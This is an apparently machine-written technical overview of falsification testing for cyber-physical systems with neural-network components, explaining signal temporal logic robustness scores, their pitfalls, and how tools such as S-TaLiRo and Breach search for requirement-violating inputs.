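# Simulation-based falsification and scenario testing of learned cyber-physical systems

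## What falsification is and which systems it tests

Falsification is a method of testing software that controls physical machinery. An engineer writes down a requirement, such as "the car never hits the obstacle ahead". An algorithm then runs a simulator repeatedly, using the earlier runs to choose the inputs for each new one, until a run breaks the requirement or the algorithm reaches its limit on runs. A run that breaks the requirement shows that the system can fail, at least in the simulator, but failing to find one does not by itself prove that the system always meets the requirement.

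Falsification is used to test cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process through sensors and actuators. Examples include autopilots, driving systems, pacemakers and engine controllers. Many now include a learned component, usually a neural network trained to interpret camera images or issue control commands.

### A car that brakes for what its camera records

An emergency braking system can use a camera to record the road ahead and a neural network to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle from each image. A controller uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force. The braking force affects how far the car is from the obstacle when the camera records the next image, so each output of the network changes its later inputs. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop.

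Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, simulated a car of this kind in which radar measures distances up to 30 metres and the network only has to report whether there is a vehicle further off. They generated road pictures that the network misread and ran the braking system on them. The car crashed when it started at 25 mph, 40 metres from a stationary vehicle that the network had missed. The same kind of mistake caused no crash at 28 mph and 50 metres, or at 24 mph and 35 metres. In another crash case, they moved the stationary vehicle sideways in the picture to where the network recognised it, and the car avoided the collision.

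So a tester cannot learn how often the car fails by counting the network's mistakes. The same researchers trained another network to spot cows on the road, and it classified 95 per cent of its validation images correctly. In simulations using images it got wrong, the car hit the cow in most runs. The accuracy figure does not show whether the other 5 per cent fall at moments when the car needs to brake.

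Some failures appear only when a driving network controls the car. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) tested two publicly available steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, offline and online in 50 randomly generated driving scenarios. In the offline test, they fed each network a fixed sequence of images and compared its steering angles with the correct ones; an average error below 2.5 degrees was a pass. In the online test, the network steered a simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. Each network passed 26 scenarios offline, but Autumn failed 22 of its 26 online, and Chauffeur failed 17. In one scenario, the steering error was under one degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. A small error points the car and its camera slightly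 the wrong way, and the next error adds to it. The offline test cannot reproduce this because its images do not depend on how the network steers.

No scenario failed offline and passed online. This finding deserves less weight than the missed failures, because Autumn kept its lane in only 4 of the 50 scenarios and Chauffeur in 9, so the offline test had little opportunity to raise a false alarm. The braking car's harmless mistakes suggest that false alarms do occur where another sensor can make up for the network. In a follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) again found that offline testing misses failures that online testing reveals. They also looked for situations in which the less resource-intensive offline test would be as accurate as the online one, but found none.

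### The basic terms

A simulator is a program that takes the state of the system and its surroundings at one instant, together with the inputs at that instant, and computes the state at the next:

$$s(t_{k+1}) = \mathrm{sim}\big(s(t_k),\, u(t_k),\, t_k\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state and $u$ is the input. Repeating the step produces a trajectory, also called a trace, which records the inputs, states and outputs of a simulated run over time.

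A requirement is a statement that each trajectory either satisfies or violates. Engineers usually write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about real-valued signals over time, so that a program can check it. The requirement normally concerns the whole car and its surroundings and does not mention the network, because, as Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) point out in *VERIFAI*, a formal specification for a perception component is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to write. For example, it is easy to write and check the requirement that the distance between the car and a cow stays above zero, but nobody has a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels show a cow.

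A requirement that something must happen at some point can be falsified only if it has a time limit. No finite run can refute "the car eventually reaches its goal", because the car might still arrive later, but a run of 100 seconds can refute "the car reaches its goal within 100 seconds". A requirement that something must never happen doesn't need a time limit, since a single collision refutes "the car never hits the obstacle ahead".

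A counterexample is a trajectory that violates the requirement, along with the inputs that produced it. Anyone who has the simulator can use those inputs to replay the failure. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the field's yearly tool competition replay the counterexamples that participants submit.

Most falsification tools need only black-box access, meaning the tester chooses inputs and observes outputs but uses nothing else. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A network with millions of weights therefore counts as a black box even when its engineers know every weight.

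### Once round the loop

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a small example. The system under test, meaning the system being checked for failures, is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Its inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325). The requirement is that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds of a 50-second drive.

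A throttle signal is a curve, and no algorithm can search every possible curve. The search therefore chooses values at a finite number of control points, and a program interpolates between them. This example has seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, evenly spaced in time, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers.

1. The search algorithm proposes ten numbers: say, full throttle at the first three control points, no throttle afterwards, and no brake at all.
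2. The simulator turns the numbers into continuous signals and runs the car for 50 seconds.
3. A monitoring program computes a score, here 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. The speed peaked at 119.6, so the score is about 0.4. The requirement holds, narrowly. (The car did go above 120 shortly afterwards, outside the window.)
4. The algorithm proposes again, now knowing that score. Full throttle at all seven control points gives a peak of 120.2 and a score of about −0.2. The requirement is broken, and the search stops with a counterexample.

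The later throttle values matter because the throttle is interpolated between control points. The third control point falls at about 17 seconds and the fourth at 25, so in the first attempt the throttle was already decreasing before the window ended.

The score is the requirement's robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. The score shows that 119.6 was a near miss, which "satisfied" alone would not. A driver would know to press the accelerator all the way down, but a conventional search algorithm receives only ten unlabelled numbers. Uniform random sampling found no violation of this requirement in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each.

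The 1,500 is the simulation budget, the maximum number of simulator runs a search may use. The competition sets this budget, and participants repeat every search ten times because most of the algorithms involve chance. The field counts runs because they are the slow part of a search, and for some industrial models a single simulation takes hours. A tool can still return something useful when the budget runs out. *S-TaLiRo*, by Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, presents an early falsification tool of the same name that gives the engineer the lowest-scoring trajectory it found, the one closest to a failure.

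The competition's benchmark models give an idea of the range of systems. Here are six, each with one requirement that the tools try to break.

| System | What the search chooses | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Car with automatic transmission | Throttle and brake | Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds |
| Five cars in a line, four of them following by algorithm | Throttle and brake of the first car | The gap between the last two never exceeds 40 in 100 seconds |
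| Levitating magnet with a neural network controller | The position the magnet should take | Whenever the magnet strays, it is back near that position within 2 seconds and remains there for 1 second |
| F-16 with automatic ground-collision avoidance | Initial roll, pitch and yaw | Altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds |
| Steam condenser with a recurrent neural network controller | An input signal between 3.99 and 4.01 | Pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35 |
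| Pacemaker | The desired lower limit on the heart rate | Between 8 and 15 paced beats in 10 seconds |

Only the magnet and the condenser contain a neural network. A black-box search works the same way with or without one, because it only supplies input numbers and observes the resulting trajectory. These models are fairly small, but researchers have applied related methods to much larger ones, including a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system and camera-driven cars in a three-dimensional simulator.

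### Can it fail, how, and how often

Finding a counterexample answers one question, whether the system can fail. An engineer may also want to know how it would most probably fail, and how often. Corso and colleagues write all three in the same notation. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances, where a disturbance is anything random in the environment that the tester may choose: a gust of wind, sensor noise, another driver's action. Let $f(x)$ be the trajectory that results, and $\psi$ the set of trajectories that satisfy the requirement. Falsification looks for any failure at all:

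$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi$$

Suppose the system under test warns pilots of approaching aircraft. A falsifier might return a near-collision in which the other pilot reverses course five times in a minute. That is a genuine counterexample, and the engineers may reasonably shrug at it. Adaptive stress testing (AST) deals with this by bringing in $p(x)$, the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the disturbances, and looking for the failure that needs the least bad luck:

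$$\arg\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{such that } f(x) \notin \psi$$

Even the likeliest failure may be very rare, or it may be one of thousands that together are common. For acceptance and certification the number that matters is the total probability of failure when the disturbances occur at random:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big]$$

The expression in the brackets is 1 for a run that fails and 0 otherwise, so its average is the failure rate. Statistical estimation approximates this average from a finite number of runs.

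The choice between the three depends mostly on what one knows and how many simulations one can run. A falsifier doesn't need $p$. The other two do, and since $p$ comes from expert judgement or recorded data, any mistake in it carries over into the answer. Estimation also needs many more runs when failures are rare, which is when safety engineers most want it. If one run in a million fails, a few thousand random runs will almost certainly contain no failure. The advantage of estimation is that it covers more of the space. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods, including AST, tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for starting with the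 probability, because a method that maps where the failures lie can answer all three questions at once.

A formal proof aims to show that every behaviour of a stated model satisfies the requirement, which none of these methods can do. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that a falsifier that finds nothing gives no guarantee of correctness, but it scales better than a prover and assumes much less about the network and its environment. A prover needs the model written out in a form it can analyse. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, summarise the 2026 proof competition for systems with neural controllers, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark was a cruise controller whose network has five layers of 20 neurons. The tools had to show that it keeps a safe distance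 for five seconds after the car in front slows down, from any starting point within a narrow range. A camera-driven car is harder to verify. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia count $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible colour images at 1000 by 600 pixels. For many practical cyber-physical systems, the general verification problem is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance of it.

### A short history

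Signal temporal logic dates from 2004. Robustness, the score that makes the search possible, came a few years later. Fainekos and Pappas wrote a user guide to TaLiRo, a program for computing robustness, in 2008 and published the theory for continuous-time signals in 2009. Donzé's toolbox Breach followed in 2010. It could compute robustness, but according to Annapureddy and colleagues, it could not yet falsify arbitrary models in Simulink, the diagram language in which much of the car and aircraft industry designs its control software. Their own tool, S-TaLiRo, did so in 2011.

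Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced AST in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). They used it to find the most likely paths to a near mid-air collision in simulations of a prototype warning system. They needed a simulator whose randomness they could control, but no access to the system's internal state.

Falsification began to cover systems with neural networks in 2017, with the braking car described above. Testing such a car requires a way to describe the roads, vehicles and weather around it. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for this, in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. About 20 lines are enough to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic. In 2019 the VerifAI toolkit combined Scenic with a falsifier. In one of its first demonstrations, the search found that a network failed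 to detect traffic cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the test car changed lanes too late and crashed.

In 2026, some falsification tools used language models to propose inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the requirement in writing and the signal names, and it outperformed the best tools from the previous year's competition on 14 of 21 requirements. In all ten trials on the transmission example, the first input it proposed made the system exceed the speed limit. Another tool of this type, GLLMPro, took part in the 2026 competition.

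## Turning a requirement into a number that can be minimised

Most falsification tools, from S-TaLiRo in 2011 to the language-model tools of 2026, try to push a requirement's robustness below zero. A program can compute robustness for any STL requirement because STL has very few building blocks, each with its own rule for computing robustness.

### The grammar and its two readings

The grammar of STL, here in the version that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, fits on one line:

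$$\varphi ::= h(x) \ge 0 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \text{true}$$

Here $\varphi$ is any formula, and $h(x) \ge 0$ is a predicate, an inequality about the values of the signals $x$ at the current time. For example, "the speed is at most 120" becomes $120 - \text{speed}(t) \ge 0$. The symbols $\neg$ and $\wedge$ mean "not" and "and". The formula with $\mathbf{U}$ ("until") means that $\varphi_2$ is true at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, and that $\varphi_1$ is true up to that moment.

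The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\mathbf{F}$, is short for "true until $\varphi$". "Always $\varphi$", written $\mathbf{G}$, is short for "not eventually not $\varphi$". "If $\varphi_1$ then $\varphi_2$" is short for "not $\varphi_1$, or $\varphi_2$". This last abbreviation causes a problem later.

Each formula has a truth value and a robustness $\rho$ at every time $t$. A trajectory satisfies a requirement if the requirement's formula is true at time 0.

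| Formula | True at time $t$ if | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h(x) \ge 0$ | the inequality holds at $t$ | $h(x(t))$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is false at $t$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ | both are true at $t$ | the smaller of $\rho(\varphi_1, t)$ and $\rho(\varphi_2, t)$ |
| $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ ("or") | at least one is true at $t$ | the larger of the two |
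| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at every time from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | the minimum of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ over those times |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at some time from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | the maximum of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ over those times |
| $\varphi_1 \mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\varphi_2$ | $\varphi_2$ is true at some $t'$ in that window, and $\varphi_1$ from $t$ until $t'$ | $\max_{t'} \min\big(\rho(\varphi_2, t'),\ \min_{t \le t'' \le t'} \rho(\varphi_1, t'')\big)$ |

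(Strictly, the minima and maxima over time are infima and suprema, since a continuous signal can approach a value without reaching it.)

The two right-hand columns are nearly the same. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) shows this by writing true as +1 and false as −1. "And" then becomes a minimum, "or" a maximum and "not" a change of sign, while a predicate contributes only the sign of $h$. Replacing that sign with $h$ itself, and keeping the other rules, gives robustness. The robustness of an "and" is therefore that of its less robust part. "Always" is an "and" over instants, so its robustness is the lowest value at any instant.

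Part of the literature instead uses metric temporal logic (MTL), an older language with the same time-bounded operators. Its basic statements are named propositions rather than inequalities. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) attach each proposition to a region of signal values and score it by the distance to the region's edge, positive inside and negative outside. This gives the same number as STL for a speed limit, but may not for a predicate that combines signals. For example, Donzé and Maler use the predicate $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2 \ge 0$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ the left side is 4, but the straight-line distance to the region's edge is only about 1.8.

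### The speed limit, worked through

The yearly competition calls its speed limit for the automatic-transmission car AT1:

$$\varphi_{\text{AT1}} = \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} < 120)$$

The predicate rule gives $120 - \text{speed}(t)$ at each instant, and the rule for "always" takes the smallest of these:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20}\big(120 - \text{speed}(t)\big) = 120 - \max_{0 \le t \le 20}\text{speed}(t)$$

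The near miss described earlier, which peaked at 119.6, therefore scores about +0.4, and the counterexample, which peaked at 120.2, scores about −0.2. In both runs, the car is fastest at second 20, the last instant of the window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call the instant that determines the score the critical time. Driving more slowly at every other instant would not have changed the score.

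### What the sign and the size guarantee

The sign of the score shows whether a run satisfies the requirement, unless the score is zero. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues write the limit in AT1 as "at most 120", whereas Khandait and colleagues write "below 120". A car that peaks at exactly 120 satisfies the first version and violates the second, but scores zero on both.

The size of the score is a safety margin. Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a signal scores $\varepsilon$, every other signal that stays within $|\varepsilon|$ of it at every instant gets the same verdict. For example, any speed curve that stays within 0.4 of the near miss also stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Donzé and Maler state the theorem for STL, but they measure distance between the values of $h$ instead of between the raw signals. So the score of 4 in the two-signal example does not mean that $x_1$ and $x_2$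 can each move by 4, and the inequality fails if both drop by 1.4.

The tube surrounds outputs, so it doesn't show how far the throttle can move before the car breaks the limit. Finding that out requires knowing something about how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs. With such knowledge, one run can cover many starting states. If all starting states near the simulated one keep the outputs within $\delta$ of the simulated trajectory, and the score is greater than $\delta$, then all of those starting states satisfy the requirement.

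The margin is also only a lower bound on the distance to violation. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal that stays at 0 must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges allow anything between −2 and 2, so the signal is 2 units from violation, but the recursive rules give a margin of 1. In their other example, no signal can violate "always, $x \ge 0$ or $x \le 0$", yet a signal that stays at 0 has a margin of 0, which a search would treat as very close to a violation. The gap comes from "or", "eventually" and "until". If a requirement contains only predicates, "and" and "always", as AT1 does, the margin of a trajectory that satisfies it is the exact distance.

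The score also does not measure margins in time. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must each become positive within a window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a single short spike, and one rises just before the deadline. All three reach the same height, so they score the same, although a slight delay would make the last one fail. Donzé and Maler define a separate measure, time robustness, for how far the times at which predicates become true or false can shift before the verdict changes.

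### Samples and rounding errors

So far the signals have been exact and continuous, but a simulator produces samples, one every 0.01 seconds in the competition. Fainekos and Pappas worked out when a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous signal. Roughly, the signal must not be able to change by more than the score between two samples, and every time window in the formula must contain enough samples. The near miss on AT1 easily meets these conditions, because the car's speed would have to rise by 0.4 in under a hundredth of a second to break the limit between samples. With one sample every three seconds, though, a monitoring program would have values for seconds 18 and 21 and miss the peak at second 20.

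The competition's AT51 is more sensitive to the sampling rate. It requires that whenever the car shifts into first gear, it stays there for 2.5 seconds. Continuous time has no "next instant", so the formula describes the shift as "not in first gear now, but in first gear at some time between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds from now". That window contains ten samples at the competition's sampling rate, but it would contain none at one sample every 0.2 seconds. "Eventually" over an empty window is false, so no shift would register and every trajectory would satisfy AT51.

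Simulators also solve their equations approximately. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) point out in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a computed score too close to zero therefore doesn't show whether the exact trajectory meets the requirement, and that engineers often don't know how close is too close. For example, the numerical error must be smaller than 0.2 for a score of −0.2 on AT1 to establish that the modelled car fails. They still think narrow passes are worth reporting, because a designer would want to see them whether or not the exact trajectory fails.

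### Where the score misleads the search

The robustness rules nest minima and maxima, so the slope of the score changes abruptly when a different instant or predicate becomes the worst one. The score is also generally non-convex, so a search that only moves downhill can get stuck in a local minimum above zero. Most falsifiers therefore avoid gradients.

The score is also flat over much of the input space. Of the ten numbers that define an input for AT1, two set the throttle at about 42 and 50 seconds, which cannot affect the speed in the first 20 seconds, so changing them never changes the score. The problem is worse for the gear requirements, because the gear takes only four values and the score jumps between a few levels. ATheNA, a competition tool that averages robustness with a score its users write by hand, used a robustness weight of zero on AT51 and on AT54, the equivalent for fourth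 gear. For AT51, the handwritten score steered the first three throttle settings towards 35, 0 and 50 per cent. ATheNA's developers arrived at such scores by "reverse-engineering the model", which a tester with only black-box access cannot do.

Then there is the scale problem, which appears when a requirement mentions signals of different sizes. AT6a is a requirement on the same car: if the engine speed $\omega$ stays below 3000 for 30 seconds, the road speed $v$ stays below 35 for the first 4. To break it, a search has to find a drive that reaches 35 within four seconds while the engine stays below 3000 throughout. Since "if" means "not, or", the score is

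$$\rho = \max\Big(\max_{0 \le t \le 30}\omega(t) - 3000,\;\; 35 - \max_{0 \le t \le 4} v(t)\Big)$$

If the engine peaks at 4000, the first term is 1000. The second term is at most 35 because the car starts from rest, so the score is 1000 at any road speed. Road speed can affect the score only when the engine's peak is 3035 or less. AT6a holds in this run only because its condition failed, although a score of 1000 looks like a comfortable margin. The run provides no evidence about how fast the car goes when the engine stays below 3000.

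The choice of units makes this better or worse. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) mentions revolutions per hour as a worse case than revolutions per minute. The same run would score 60,000 in revolutions per hour.

Joining requirements with "and" has the same weakness. Suppose an engineer adds a check to AT1 that the gear stays below 5. The car has only four gears, so the check always passes. But the score is the smaller of the two margins, and the gear margin is 1 in fourth gear, so a drive that peaks at 90 and one that peaks at 118 both score 1. Dividing each margin by the signal's usual range helps only partly. The gear margin becomes 1/4 and the speed margin $(120 - v)/120$, so the gear margin still sets the score for any drive in fourth gear that peaks below 90.

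None of this makes a requirement impossible to falsify, but the search loses the guidance that was supposed to make it better than random sampling. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that uniform random sampling falsified AT6a in all ten attempts, after 74 simulations on average.

### Repairing the score

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini addressed the scale problem with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options and gradually favours those that have brought higher rewards. In their method, the options are the parts of an "and" or an "or", and the reward is the search's progress in lowering the chosen part's score. The method still worked when they changed the scales, and it outperformed a leading tool of the time.

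The competition tool ForeSee applies a similar idea to the whole formula. It treats the formula as a tree, with the full requirement at the top and the predicates at the bottom, and picks a path down to one predicate. It computes margins along that path and only true or false for everything off it, so it never has to compare the margins of two different parts. The resulting score is called QB-robustness (for "quantitative" and "Boolean"), and a positive or negative value gives the correct verdict whichever path ForeSee picks. In the example with the redundant gear check, the path through speed gives 120 minus the peak speed, and the gear margin no longer affects the score.

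In AT6a, following a single path through the formula removes the masking but leaves a flat region where the score is constant. On the path through engine speed, the score is the engine's peak minus 3000 if the car reached 35 in time, and otherwise a constant, because the requirement already holds. On the path through road speed, the score is 35 minus the peak speed if the engine stayed below 3000, and otherwise a constant. Nobody can tell from the formula alone which path will work better, so ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more trials on the branches that have done well so far while still trying the others. At the end of each path it tries, an ordinary numerical optimiser searches for inputs that lower that path's score, and the result guides the next choice of path. This search also uses up simulations on paths that turn out not to help.

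Smooth semantics deals with the kinks instead. It replaces the hard minimum with a formula that has a slope everywhere, for instance

$$\operatorname{softmin}(a_1, \dots, a_n) = -\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k a_i}$$

where a larger $k$ gives a closer approximation. Every $a_i$ now has some influence on the result, which also makes the landscape less flat. The cost is accuracy near zero, since this softmin can fall below the true minimum by up to $(\log n)/k$. AT1 has 2,001 samples in its window, so with $k = 10$ the error could be as large as 0.76, more than the whole margin of the near miss. A tool that searches with this score has to confirm any violation with the exact one. Other versions average over time instead. All of them suit methods that follow gradients, such as the automatic design of controllers, better than black-box testing, where the simulator supplies no gradient to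 follow.

Causation monitoring scores each instant of a run instead of the whole run. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) starts from monitors that check a system while it runs. At each moment, such a monitor computes the best robustness that the finished trajectory could still achieve. In the paper's example, a vehicle must stay below speed 10 for 100 time units. It goes over the limit at time 20 and is 5 over by time 30, so the best achievable score falls to −5 and stays there. The monitor's output therefore doesn't show that the vehicle drops below the limit at time 35 or that it breaks the limit again between 40 and 45.

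Zhang and colleagues instead compute how far the current instant is from contributing to a violation. For a plain speed limit this is just the limit minus the current speed. It takes more work for a conditional such as "whenever the speed exceeds 10, the car decelerates within 5 time units". In their worked case, the car is above 10 from time 20 and does not start to decelerate until time 30. At time 30 the causation score is the largest of three numbers:

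- −3, because the speed at time 25 was 3 over the threshold;
- −3, because the acceleration never came closer than 3 to turning negative in the five units after that;
- −5, because the acceleration at time 30 itself is 5.

So the score at time 30 is −3. By time 35 the car is slowing down and the score is +5, but the classic monitor still reports a violation.

No information is lost, since the lowest causation score up to any moment equals the classic monitor's value at that moment. A search that builds its input step by step can use the extra detail, and the competition tool CRLFal uses causation scores as rewards for a learning algorithm. But causation scores don't help with the scale problem. The three numbers above are a speed and two accelerations, and the rules compare them as though they had the same units.

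### When the formula says the wrong thing

A search lowers the score of the formula it is given, which may not be the formula its author intended. Abbas and colleagues provide an accidental example. They want to require that the vehicle speed always stays under 120 or the engine speed always stays below 4500. They let $p_1$ stand for a vehicle speed of 120 or more and $p_2$ for an engine speed of 4500 or more, but print the requirement as "always $p_1$ or always $p_2$", without the two negations it needs. A stationary car violates the printed formula. Their second version, "not both eventually $p_1$ and eventually $p_2$", which they describe as equivalent, is correct. A mistake that makes a requirement too easy to violate is easy to catch, because the first simulation returns a counterexample. AT51 with too few samples is instead too hard to violate, so the engineer would see only a search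 that never finds a counterexample.

Other choices are valid but change which failures count as serious. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalised 19 driving rules, each with a score that grows as the violation gets worse. They tried scoring the rule on keeping a safe distance from other vehicles by both the largest shortfall during the drive and the sum of all shortfalls. Suppose one car comes a metre too close for a single instant and another comes 0.3 metres too close at ten instants. The first car does worse on the largest shortfall (1 against 0.3), but the second does worse on the sum (3 against 1). They first scored leaving the road by the area of the car that lies outside it. That number stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so they added the square of the car's distance from the road. They scored collisions by kinetic energy, which distinguishes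 a graze from a crash.

Real driving involves many rules at once, and joining them with "and" loses information. A joint requirement fails as soon as any part of it does, so a counterexample to one part may leave the others untested. AT6a has two variants, AT6b and AT6c, with higher speed limits over longer periods, and the competition also includes a version that joins all three. Random sampling falsified the joint version after 59 simulations on average, compared with 74, 251 and 185 for the separate ones.

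Rules can also conflict. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it. That manoeuvre fails the requirement "no collision and stay in lane", though few people would want the car to do anything else. To handle such conflicts, they use a rulebook, which is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule has a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it, and a trajectory's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. One four-rule rulebook has weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a car that collides (8) and also passes too close on the right (1) gets 9. With these weights, breaking a rule always adds more to the error value than breaking every rule ranked below it. Their rules and rankings agreed well with a public dataset of human preferences between driving trajectories. But the error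 value depends only on which rules the car breaks, so it has the same flat steps as the gear requirements, and a search still needs each rule's own margin to get from one step to the next.

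## How S-TaLiRo and Breach search for a violating input

S-TaLiRo and Breach, two widely used falsification tools, search for inputs with negative robustness in much the same way. The engineer describes the input signals with a short list of numbers, and a general-purpose optimiser adjusts those numbers using only the robustness scores of earlier runs.

### From a pedal movement to ten numbers

The competition samples the car with automatic transmission every 0.01 seconds, so a throttle signal for a 50-second drive has 5,001 values. A search could treat each value as a separate variable, but Abbas and colleagues consider that infeasible for long simulations with fast sampling. The seven throttle and three brake control points in the earlier example, about 8 and 25 seconds apart, reduce each candidate input to a point in a ten-dimensional box:

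$$[0,100]^7 \times [0,325]^3$$

Interpolation turns the point back into two signals. Under the simplest rule, each value holds until the next control point. Linear interpolation instead draws a straight line between neighbouring values $\lambda_{i-1}$ and $\lambda_i$, which apply at times $\tau_{i-1}$ and $\tau_i$:

$$u(t) = (1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{i-1} + \alpha\,\lambda_i, \qquad \alpha = \frac{t-\tau_{i-1}}{\tau_i-\tau_{i-1}}$$

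Some engineers prefer a smooth curve through the points.

Each choice excludes some drives. With linear interpolation, the throttle needs more than eight seconds to go from 0 to 100, so no candidate represents a driver who floors the pedal and lifts off two seconds later. The brake signal can change slope only at second 25, which rules out brief braking between seconds 10 and 15. Holding each value constant allows sudden jumps, but only at the control points. An unsuccessful search provides no evidence about the excluded drives, however many simulations it used.

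The input ranges also exclude some drives. Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015) proposed the transmission model as a shared benchmark in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*, with a brake range of 0 to 100. Their brake input also represents load on the engine, such as from a hill, and they say its range should depend on the load the engineer wants to model.

More control points would let the search cover more drives, but the box grows quickly. With only ten levels per number, ten dimensions give ten billion candidates, and doubling the number of control points squares that figure. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, point out that engineers need good insight into the system to choose the number well. Their tool, SITAR, starts with a coarse grid of times and values and refines it if the search fails. It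 also keeps a list of the inputs it has tried to avoid simulating them again. The choice also affects comparisons between tools, and Ernst et al. (2019), in *ARCH-COMP 2019*, describe a competition track that prescribes the format of the input signals to make results more comparable.

### Choosing the next ten numbers

Uniform random sampling draws each number independently from its range, runs the simulator and checks the sign of the score. It assumes nothing about the system. Because no draw depends on an earlier one, the search can't get stuck, but it also never improves. If violating inputs fill a fraction $v$ of the box (the falsifying volume), then $N$ draws include at least one with probability $1-(1-v)^N$. For 1,500 draws, that is 78 per cent if $v$ is one in a thousand and 0.15 per cent if $v$ is one in a million. The speed limit AT1 is a hard case. Full throttle for the whole drive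 brings the speed to only 120.2, so the violating inputs presumably lie in one small corner of the box, with the early throttle values near 100 and the early brake values near 0.

Simulated annealing assumes that similar inputs usually get similar scores. It keeps a current input $x$ and proposes another, $x'$. In the version that Abbas and colleagues built into S-TaLiRo, the program picks a random direction from $x$, works out how far it can go without leaving the box, and chooses a point along that line. It then simulates $x'$ and moves there with probability

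$$\min\big(1,\; e^{-\beta\,(f(x')-f(x))}\big)$$

where $f$ is the robustness. The search therefore always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a setback, which is how it climbs out of a local minimum. Suppose the current score is 0.4 and the proposal scores 1.4. With $\beta = 1$ the search accepts the proposal 37 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ less than 1 per cent. Textbook versions raise $\beta$ gradually. Abbas and colleagues instead adjust it during the search so that about half the proposals succeed.

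They also prove that, in the long run, the search visits low-scoring inputs exponentially more often than high-scoring ones. Reaching that point may take a very large number of simulations, though, and a search limited to 1,500 can easily stay in one local minimum throughout. On a plateau, where scores are equal, the search accepts every proposal and moves at random.

The cross-entropy method works with a probability distribution over the whole box instead of a single current input. One iteration draws a batch of, say, 100 inputs, simulates them all, keeps the ten with the lowest scores and refits the distribution to those ten, so the next batch comes from a more promising part of the box. The method assumes that good inputs cluster in a shape the distribution can describe. If one good cluster has high early throttle and another has high late throttle, a distribution with a single peak may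 settle between them, where there are no good inputs. The distribution can also narrow around the first decent cluster, so that the search stops exploring.

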